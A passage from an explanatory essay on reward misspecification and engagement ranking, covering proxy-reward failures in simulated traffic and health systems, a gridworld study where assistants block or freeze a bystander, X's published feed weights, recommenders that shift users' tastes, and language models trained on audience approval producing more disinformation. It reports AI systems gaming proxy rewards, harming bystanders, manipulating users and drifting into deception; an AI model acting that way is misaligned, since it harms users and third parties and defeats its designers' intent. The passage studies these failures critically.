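| Traffic | Used average velocity in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measured velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic rules | Gave too little weight to health | No | No |
| Epidemic rules | Omitted political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Penalised jerky movement too little | No | No |
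| Atari game | Added a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Used health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward. Only one of the four that gave something the wrong weight did so, compared with four of the five that omitted something, measured something else or measured only part of the road. This suggests that leaving a quantity out is worse than giving it too little weight, though nine hand-built proxies are too few to establish it. Longer training can also increase optimisation pressure. In the Atari game, the proxy that penalised jerky movement too little did no damage as the networks grew, but it lowered the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained a system for longer.

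Two of the five failures depend on Pan and colleagues' choice of true reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed social distancing earlier and kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may cause public unrest, but many health officials would probably welcome the result. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. That is worse only for a patient who cares more about cost than about this risk, such as one who struggles to afford the drug.

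In the four cases with an abrupt shift, the true reward dropped at a certain network size, and the system's behaviour usually changed in kind. On the ramp, networks up to a certain size merged and larger ones stopped, with no gradual delay in merging as size increased. Engineers who tested only small networks and extrapolated the trend would have had little warning of the change.

Checking whether the proxy usually agrees with the true reward would not have been enough either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each system they examined, and it was positive in most cases, even where the true reward later fell. The exception was the merging car with the velocity proxy, where the correlation was negative, so this check might have caught the problem. For the same car, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with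 those of a policy that people had already approved. Given one bad policy and one acceptable one, two of their three detectors picked out the bad one only 53% and 55% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

A poor proxy caused the harm Pan and colleagues observed to the merging car, but a missing constraint could cause a similar harm after somebody fixed the proxy. Putting commute time in the objective would penalise stopping on the ramp, but not always enough to prevent it. Suppose the highway carries 300 cars, and each saves 10 seconds if one car waits on the ramp for 40 minutes. The wait adds 2,400 seconds and saves 3,000, so the average commute gets shorter, and a system that measured commutes perfectly would still keep the passenger waiting unless a constraint, such as a maximum wait, prevented it.

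### Cars the simulator did not count

The proxy at least accounts for the passenger on the ramp, since a stationary car lowers the average. In the traffic study by Jang and colleagues, the proxy left out some drivers entirely.

Researchers trained two simulated self-driving cars to lead groups of cars into a roundabout, one from the north and one from the west. The reward was higher when the cars in the simulation drove close to the maximum speed. Without further penalties, the policy learned to block one entry route so that cars on the other could drive extremely fast. The simulator did not register a car's speed until the car had entered the road, so the cars held up behind the blockage did not reduce the reward.

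A city could make the same mistake if it measured traffic on its highways but not on its local streets. Pan and colleagues call this a scope error, meaning that the designers measure the right thing over too small an area. A system that optimised the city's measurements would push congestion onto the local streets, where the residents would be bystanders only because the city had put no sensors there.

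Jang and colleagues stopped the blocking by adding two penalties, which together subtract 2.5 for each stationary car at each time step. The policy can earn at most 1 per time step, so a single stationary car outweighs the largest possible reward. The penalties still apply only to cars that have entered the simulation. They work because the car causing the blockage has already entered and must stop or crawl to block the road. A system that could close the road another way, such as by turning a traffic light red, might avoid the penalties.

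With the penalties in place, the policy learned to slow the car from the west before the roundabout so that the group from the north could merge smoothly, and then to speed it up again. Jang and colleagues tested this on small cars in a 1:25 scale model city. Compared with ordinary driving, their better policy cut the average time in the system from 15.7 to 14.8 seconds and the longest time from 24.0 to 18.7 seconds. The exact gains are uncertain because they averaged only three runs with the policy and compared them with a single run of ordinary driving.

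The average velocity in these runs fell from 0.26 to 0.23 metres per second even though journeys became shorter. The reverse happened on Pan and colleagues' highway. An engineer who judged the model city by average velocity would have rejected the better policy. Both policies hold somebody back so that others can move, but the roundabout is acceptable because the cars from the west wait for a few seconds instead of indefinitely.

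### An assistant that helps one person at another's expense

In these traffic experiments, the system's score covers a whole group of people, whereas a personal assistant serves one person in a space that others share. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of simulations called Disempower-Grid to study what happens to the others.

Each simulation takes place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach a goal square, but the boxes block their way. When one of them reaches a goal, a new one appears somewhere else. An assistant learns to move the boxes to help the user, and its objective doesn't include the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts at random, 100 for each of four levels of capability. The weakest assistant has a body on the grid and can only push boxes. The next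 can also pull them. The third has no body and can move any box at any time. The strongest can also freeze the bystander for three time steps at any time.

They trained assistants with each of two objectives in every layout. One, called Goal Inference, rewards the assistant for helping the user reach the goal the user seems to be pursuing. The other rewards it for maximising the user's empowerment, which measures how much the user's actions determine where the user ends up. An assistant can increase the user's empowerment without knowing what the user wants.

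Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and their later position, I(A; S), measured in bits. Suppose someone chooses at random among four moves. If each leads to a different square, the empowerment one step ahead is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves, so that both leave the person where they were, it is 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, every move has the same result and the empowerment is zero. Yang and colleagues measure empowerment three steps ahead.

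They define an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. Their theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Suppose that, over an episode, the trained assistant takes 10 more actions that help the user at the bystander's expense than the random one does, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits. The bystander then loses at least 3 bits, and is worse off overall unless the assistant's other actions make up the loss. The theorem is little more than bookkeeping, but it shows that the harm depends both on whether the layout offers such opportunities and on how often the assistant takes them.

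The assistants disempowered the bystander in between 27% and 96% of layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues examined a few of the layouts with the most disempowerment, so their examples show how severe the harm can get rather than how common each kind is. The assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander repeatedly tried to reach it. The assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user moved that way, though it did not learn this in every training run. Neither assistant had information about the bystander's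 goal, so the blocking was presumably a side effect.

In another layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box. An assistant that could move any box left this one in place, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner and freeing the bystander earned no reward. Yang and colleagues describe this as harm by omission. The bystander is no worse off than with no assistant, and the result counts as disempowerment only because the comparison is with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by chance.

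Under Goal Inference, the assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly, whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the bystander's movements act as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and that freezing removes that noise. An assistant that maximises empowerment predicts the user's future assuming that the bystander moves at random, so according to Yang and colleagues it already allows for those movements and has less reason to stop them. This explanation is plausible, and it would make freezing a case of removing a person as an obstacle. However, they did not test it separately, for example by measuring how much faster the user reached the goal while the bystander was frozen.

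Making the assistant more capable did not always increase harm. With the empowerment objective, the rate fell significantly, from 56% to 31%, when the assistant could move any box instead of only pushing and pulling nearby ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident. Under Goal Inference, the same change made no significant difference, and adding the ability to freeze raised the rate from 58% to 96%.

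The choice of objective mattered more as the assistant became more capable. The rates under the two objectives did not differ significantly for the assistants with bodies, but they differed by 27 percentage points for the assistant that could move any box and by 69 for the one that could also freeze. The layouts cannot explain the gap, because both objectives were tested on the same ones.

The percentages count any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so about half of the layouts would show a drop even if helping the user were as likely to benefit the bystander as to harm them. The 96% is therefore far stronger evidence of systematic harm than rates such as 43% or 56%. In most layouts, the assistants at 27% and 31% left the bystander no worse off than a random assistant would have. Yang and colleagues also placed the user in a confined spot with boxes alongside, so the layouts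 are not representative of ordinary shared spaces. In a preliminary trial, including the bystander's empowerment in the objective reduced the harm, but the user received less reward.

The bystander in these simulations follows a fixed policy and never adapts to the assistant. If a robot kept blocking a real person, they could complain to its owner, find another route or switch the robot off.

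## How engagement ranking scores posts and what the score leaves out

A social media feed compares posts much as the delivery robot compared its three ways past a pedestrian, but it has many more options. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses the company's published code to trace the four stages that run when someone opens the main feed on X, formerly Twitter. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would respond to each one. Next, filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged for safety. Finally, the software assembles the feed from the best-scoring posts, with advertisements in between.

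The models give each post several numbers, such as the probability that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the probability of a like and w₁ the weight on likes. The models estimate the probabilities from users' past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights.

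With the default settings in the 2025 code, the software then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author, and by 0.75 if the post is a reply. A reply from someone the user does not follow therefore keeps about 56% of its score.

### The weights X has published

Twitter published the weights of its engagement formula in spring 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had disclosed such a formula before. Twitter adjusted the weights often and stored them separately from its code.

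Twitter's algorithm gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to the third-party *Engagement Weight Calculator*, so a given probability of a reply added 27 times as much to the score as the same probability of a like. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reports that a retweet counted twice as much as a like. The highest weight was for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives it as 75, or 150 times the weight of a like.

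Later releases at first revealed less. The code from September 2025 set all 30 weights to zero by default and left out the real values, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which reactions the models predicted but not which ones raised a post's score. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X released new ranking code based on the language model Grok in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised to release updated code every four weeks.

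X published working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that a like still has a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply now has only 5. Among familiar actions, copying a link to share the post has the largest positive weight, 20. Pressing "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, muting the author −58.8 and reporting the post −234.

X multiplies the weights, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, by the probability that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not by the number of people who have done so. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. For example, if a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report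 cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct them.

Published code is still weak evidence of how a feed behaves. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot tell from the code which parts are running or how often they affect what people see. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers cannot study them.

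### How the weight on replies lifts an insult

Suppose two posts are competing for the top place in a feed. In one, a plumber explains how to thaw a frozen pipe. The other mocks a waitress, by name, for getting a bill wrong. The weights in this table are published, but the probabilities are invented. For simplicity, "not interested" stands for all negative feedback short of a report.

| Predicted action | Plumber's post | Insulting post | 2023 weight | 2026 weight |
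|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 12% | 4% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 3% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 1% | 6% | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" | 0.05% | 0.4% | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | 0% | 0.02% | −369 | −234 |
| **Score with 2023 weights** | **0.188** | **0.470** | | |
| **Score with 2026 weights** | **0.118** | **0.110** | | |

The user is three times as likely to like the plumber's post, but the insult ranks far higher under the 2023 weights. Almost all of the insult's score comes from replies, many of which would presumably be from people defending the waitress or telling the author to be ashamed. The formula adds the same amount for those replies as for any others.

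With the 2026 weights, the plumber's advice narrowly outranks the insult. A reply weight of 5.2 instead of 5 would put the insult back on top. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the August code, X also raises the reply weight to 20 for original posts by the user's mutual followers. If both posts came from mutual followers, the insult would score 1.01 and the plumber's advice 0.27.

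### Who is missing from the sum

Every term in the formula concerns something the viewer does with the post. If he spends half an hour arguing about the waitress and wishes the next morning that he had gone to bed, his regret affects the score only if it leads him to mute somebody or press a button. Likes and replies are proxies for what he wants from the feed, and he loses that half hour because they measure it badly.

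A better measure would not help the waitress if the viewer enjoys the joke, and it would not help the shopkeeper in the false rumour either. The waitress may not have an account, and the formula has no term for her humiliation or for the customers who now come to stare at her. It also leaves out the effects on her employer, and on her children if their classmates see the post.

The negative weights penalise a post for displeasing viewers, not for harming the waitress it mocks. The people most likely to enjoy the post are the least likely to report it, so the penalty is smallest for the audience that likes the insult most. The filters work more like constraints because they remove a post regardless of its score, but mocking someone over a bill may not break any rule.

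Under Everitt and colleagues' test for incentives, the viewer's anger is an instrumental harm. It makes him reply, which puts it on the path from the feed's decision to its score. The waitress's distress is usually a side effect, because the feed would get the same replies if she never heard about the post. Her distress would also be on the path if she had an account and answered her critics, and her answers drew in more of them.

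A viewer can also raise the score without pressing anything. Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula appeared not to count how long people pause on a post, because counting it would promote "trashy content" that people stare at but would never share. According to JOPR, the August 2026 weights do count it, adding 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing. Thirty seconds of predicted viewing would therefore add 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like, even if the post horrifies the reader.

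### One reaction at a time, or many

A ranker that predicts only the next reaction to a post can do harm by selecting insults that people have written. It needs no plan and no model of how insults make people angry and lead them to reply, only past data in which similar posts got many replies.

A system trained to maximise engagement over weeks or months can gain in another way. Let r(a, u) be the engagement that post a gets from a user with tastes u. A one-step ranker chooses the post with the highest r(a, u), then does the same again for the next place in the feed. A long-run system chooses a policy to maximise the expected total

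r(a₁, u₁) + r(a₂, u₂) + r(a₃, u₃) + …,

where u₂ depends on u₁ and a₁, because seeing the first post may change the user's tastes. The long-run system can therefore accept a worse result now if the post makes the user easier to engage later.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of gardening posts and 25% of posts about a political scandal, but after he has seen ten scandal posts, his click rate on them rises to 60%. A one-step ranker shows him gardening every time and gets 30 clicks from 100 posts. A long-run system shows him only scandal posts and gets 2.5 clicks from the first ten and 54 from the other ninety, or 56.5 in total. Its running total overtakes the one-step ranker's at the twelfth post.

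A one-step ranker can also change his tastes. If he had started out clicking on 31% of scandal posts, the ranker would have chosen them from the beginning, and he would still have become hooked. The change would be a side effect, because the ranker would have made the same choices if his tastes had stayed fixed.

Russell's claim that feeds make their users more predictable is about systems that pursue a long-term objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that content-selection algorithms "will, in pursuit of their long-term objective, learn to manipulate humans". His only citation for this is a magazine article he co-wrote. He is more careful about the consequences, saying only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism. His claim is a deduction from the algorithms' objective, and it assumes that the feed has a long-term objective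 and that the system can find posts that change people in a profitable way.

Predictability helps a feed get more clicks only when the feed would otherwise guess wrong about what a user wants. A user who predictably ignores every post gives it no clicks. Suppose a woman wants football on some days and cookery on others, and the feed cannot tell which. She clicks on 60% of posts that match her mood and 10% of those that do not, so the feed averages 35% by guessing. If she loses her interest in cookery and wants football every day, the feed can show her only football and get clicks on 60% of posts.

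Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated users in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They trained a simple learning algorithm to recommend political news, and it consistently learned to polarise the users with its early recommendations, because later ones that catered to their new views then got more clicks. This confirms that ordinary reinforcement learning can find the strategy when it exists. But Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rules for how the users' interests changed, so we can't infer from the experiment whether real readers would respond the same way.

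In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Russell and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of users' past behaviour to predict, before a recommender was deployed, how it would change users' tastes. They compared the predicted shifts with shifts they considered safe, such as the way tastes would drift without the recommender's influence. In simulation, recommenders trained for long-run engagement had an incentive to move users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Penalising unsafe shifts removed this manipulative behaviour, and the recommender still produced engagement.

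Their users were simulated too, and somebody has to decide which shifts in taste are safe. If a feed leads a teenager to take up chess, her tastes end up far from where they would have drifted without it, but few people would want to prevent that.

The formula X has published looks mostly like a one-step ranker, because it scores a user's predicted reactions to a single post. The weight of 4 for following the author is a partial exception, since a follow changes what the user will see later. The company could also introduce a long-run objective through its choice of weights. Platforms adjust weights frequently and can test new ones on groups of users. If managers keep the weights that bring people back most often over several months, they may select ones that make users more compulsive or more partisan, even though nobody intended this and the ranker itself predicts only the next reaction.

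### Writers who adapt to the score

So far the set of posts has been fixed, but writers can see which posts do well. If an insult gets sixty replies and the plumber's post gets two, whoever wrote the insult has a reason to insult somebody else tomorrow, and the plumber has little reason to post again. Writers then search for high scores too, which adds to the optimisation pressure from the ranker.

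El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this kind of adaptation with language models as the writers. In the social media part of the experiment, a model wrote pairs of posts about the same news article. Another language model, playing 20 different characters, chose its preferred post from each pair. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning posts. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments. They repeated the procedure for sales pitches and election statements, using two small open models, Qwen and Llama.

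The most often quoted result is that a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures come from one model, Qwen, trained with text feedback. The 7.5% means that the trained model won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained one. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts in a test on 1,024 articles. In El and Zou's example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

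Llama's posts also became more popular with the simulated audience, but its disinformation fell instead of rising, from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback and to 6.64% with the simpler method. Even after training, Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama did. So training for an audience's approval can increase disinformation, but it does not always do so.

The paper's summary pairs some of its other figures misleadingly. The 6.3% rise in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are Qwen's, and Qwen's votes rose by only 2.4 points.

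The broad pattern holds after these corrections. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Some of the increases were tiny. The share of Qwen's posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose from 1.60% to 1.86%, an increase of about three posts in a thousand. Real people judged only the sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment does not show that real readers of a feed would reward the invented details.

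### A mistake, or what the company wanted

A critic could object that none of this is a specification error. If a company wants advertising revenue and engagement brings it, the feed is working as its owners intended. Calling the objective badly chosen makes a business decision sound like an engineer's mistake.

Some researchers treat it as a mistake. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed tended to amplify posts that conflicted with users' values. The study's senior author thinks platforms misread angry engagement as a wish to see more of the same. El and Zou's explanation is closer to the critic's: the public is usually the one harmed by deception and disinformation, while the organisations that deploy the systems keep the gains.

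The objection is right about who is responsible, but bystanders are still harmed. The waitress needs a constraint on the feed even if it does exactly what its owners want, and the company may have no commercial reason to adopt one. Better measurement may fix the harm if it is a mistake, but if it is a choice, somebody has to change what the company gains or loses from it.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people, especially friends and family, over passive watching. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked internal documents, that the scoring gave a like 1 point and a substantial comment 30. Comments were a poor proxy for meaningful contact, since quarrels produce them too. According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts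 toward outrage because such posts now reached more people.

Facebook's staff tested a remedy by reducing the boost for posts that the software predicted people would pass on in long chains. In early tests on political and health content, less false information spread, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects. The Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was unwilling to extend it more widely if that meant a material loss of the interactions the feed was built to maximise. If the account is accurate, managers by then knew about the trade-off and, for other subjects, chose to protect interactions.

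Zuckerberg rejected the accusation that Facebook promotes anger for profit, saying that advertisers do not want to appear beside angry content. He also said the company expected the 2018 change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, but made it because research suggested it would be better for their well-being. The leaked documents are good evidence of what some employees concluded and told their managers, but much weaker evidence of how far the change in ranking altered politics outside the company.

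In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of their users' posts. Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection does not cover a platform's own design decisions, which would include the weights it uses to rank posts. The question is unsettled, since the Supreme Court declined in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) to decide whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations.

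Families and school districts suing Meta, Google and other companies mainly allege that design features such as endless scrolling keep children using the apps compulsively, which the companies deny. These claims concern harm to the apps' own users. Someone in the waitress's position would instead have to argue that the company's ranking, and not just the author's insult, caused her loss.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to public health, elections and fundamental rights. It names the design of recommender systems as a factor in these risks. A platform could therefore be held responsible for harm to people who have never used it.

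In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act for breaches involving its blue checkmark, advertising repository and researchers' access to data, not for its ranking. The checkmark looks like a sign of verified identity, though anyone can buy it. Bekavac and Mayer found that it had also affected ranking. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input, and the release does not show how much this affects ranking.

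## What experiments show about engagement ranking and harm

X's published weights show how its feed scores a post, but not what people see or how it affects them. Engagement ranking harms people in the way Russell describes only if it favours harmful posts, those posts bring in engagement that other posts would not, and somebody is worse off as a result. Researchers have tested these conditions on real users, mostly without the platforms' help, by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records or rearranges their feed.

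### Whether the ranking favours hostile posts

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two versions of the Twitter feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The chronological list already reflects the user's choice of whom to follow, so the comparison helps to isolate what the ranking adds. The users then rated the posts from both lists, mixed in random order.

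The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards their authors' political opponents, by 0.24 SD. A standard deviation measures how widely the chronological posts vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological posts and more hostile than about 59%. Among political posts alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. The ranked posts also made users feel slightly worse about their own political opponents, by 0.17 SD.

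Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it. Overall, users rated the ranked posts slightly higher than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but they rated the ranked political posts lower (by 0.18 SD). Engagement is therefore a poor proxy for what users say they want from political posts.

A better proxy solved only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each feed from the ten posts the user most wanted, it contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's version, mainly because it dropped posts by the user's opponents and posts that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so the new feed did little to protect the people they targeted.

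Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many posts tied. Changing the rule slightly, to break ties in favour of the less hostile post, worked better. It greatly reduced the extra hostility without showing users more posts from their own side.

The users in this study were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they had to read posts they might normally have scrolled past. The algorithm also influences the chronological list, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The comparison may therefore understate the ranking's effect over several years.

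*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred X users in summer 2023. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed, and posts by political activists were 27% more common.

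These audits show what the ranking selects but not how it comes to do so. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied one possible mechanism on a small news site they had built. Participants saw a ranked list of articles, clicked on one and could then highlight it, much as they might like or share a post. Each choice raised the article's position for later participants.

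In one version of the site, highlights earned an article nothing extra and all participants saw the same ranking. In the other, highlights counted for much more, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate rankings. In the strongest setting of the underlying model, a highlight is worth 100 clicks, so one enthusiast who clicks on an article and highlights it adds 101 points, while 100 moderates who only click add 100.

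People with extreme views highlighted articles more often, so the articles they liked rose in the ranking. Less extreme people on the same side then saw those articles near the top and clicked on them more. What people read became more extreme and more divided, although the ranking formula took no account of an article's politics. The experiment changed the reward for highlights and the separate rankings together, and only simulations distinguish their effects. It also did not measure whether people's beliefs changed.

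Good evidence shows that Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier and more hostile posts in 2023. This is the best-supported of the three steps, though a platform with different ranking weights could get a different result.

### Whether hostile posts bring in engagement

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid toxic posts from users to measure what platforms gain from such posts. In summer 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, and used a browser extension to record their normal use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from about half of them.

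Software scored each text by predicting the share of human judges who would call it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid any text that scored above 0.3, which corresponds to three judges in ten. This removed about 7% of what the platforms served and reduced the average toxicity of what users saw by 73%.

Users with filtered feeds spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9%) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (7%). Their time on Twitter did not change significantly, though they opened it less often. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand views, the lost Facebook advertisements were worth about 1.5 cents per user per day. That is very little per user, but a company that depends on advertising would notice a 27% fall across all its users.

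Hiding any 7% of a feed, toxic or not, might make it less engaging, and this experiment had no group with randomly hidden posts. A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people makes that explanation less likely. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing extra for it. Some evidence also suggested that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. A hateful post could therefore get more clicks from readers who would rather not have seen it.

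The users with the filter also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose part of its audience to competitors that still show them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept these main conclusions when they revised the paper in May 2026.

An experiment in India found a much larger loss of time spent on the platform. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a platform similar to TikTok, which gave 2 million users randomly chosen posts while another 6 million kept their personalised feeds. Kalra counted political posts as toxic if they abused or threatened India's Muslim minority. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform.

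The random feed removed all personalisation, so the 35% doesn't measure the effect of removing toxic posts alone. A user who opened the app for cricket and film songs might get recipes and devotional videos instead. If he leaves, nobody can tell whether he would have stayed had the platform removed only the toxic posts.

The 27% fall in toxic posts viewed is also hard to interpret. Users with random feeds viewed 14% fewer posts overall, so they would have seen about 14% fewer toxic posts even if the mix had stayed the same. The toxic share of what they viewed fell by only about 15%. Users who had previously seen the largest number of toxic posts saw 49% fewer of them than similar users with personalised feeds. But users who had seen the smallest number saw 13 in the month instead of 10, because a random feed includes posts that their personalised feed had left out.

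Two later experiments changed part of the feed and left the rest personalised. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports one of them, on 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. It flagged posts that expressed at least four, and these posts made up about 11% of users' feeds. For a week, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds it left unchanged.

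Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The repost rate was 0.46% for users who saw fewer flagged posts and 0.74% for their control group, so a larger experiment might find that hostile posts increase engagement a little.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Its 9,386 participants included a control group with ordinary feeds.

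- One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- The fifth added news from reliable outlets with varied politics.

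The table compares the change in daily minutes with the result of hiding toxic posts in 2022.

| Platform | Hiding toxic posts | Average of the five alternative rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −1.3 | −0.37 |
| YouTube | −0.6 | Not tested |
| X (formerly Twitter) | −0.35 (not significant) | +0.32 |
| Reddit | Not tested | −0.2 |

The increase in time spent on X is surprising, because no alternative could keep people longer if X's ranking already made them stay as long as possible. The ranking may be maximising something else, such as replies, or may not be maximising time very well. Either way, a company in that position could make its feed less hostile without losing viewing time. However, the alternative ranking designed to appeal to both parties reduced time on X.

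Hostile posts therefore probably bring in some extra engagement on Facebook, but the evidence for X (formerly Twitter) is mixed. No experiment has found that removing only hostile posts reduces usage by anywhere near the 35% lost in India.

### Whether feeds change their users

Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the other. This polarisation harms the people users are hostile towards as well as the users themselves.

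During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Stray and colleagues list related experiments on Meta's platforms that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. These did not change political attitudes either.

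The Meta experiment with chronological feeds tested the effect of switching ranking off, while Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching it off and on. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted some of their opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

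Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed did not reverse these opinions. A lack of data probably does not explain this, because three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment. Affective polarisation did not change significantly in either direction.

A change of opinion isn't necessarily a harm, and engagement ranking may not be the only cause. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the effects depend partly on the preferences of the platform's owner, but they cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change people's opinions, but weaker evidence that maximising engagement causes the change.

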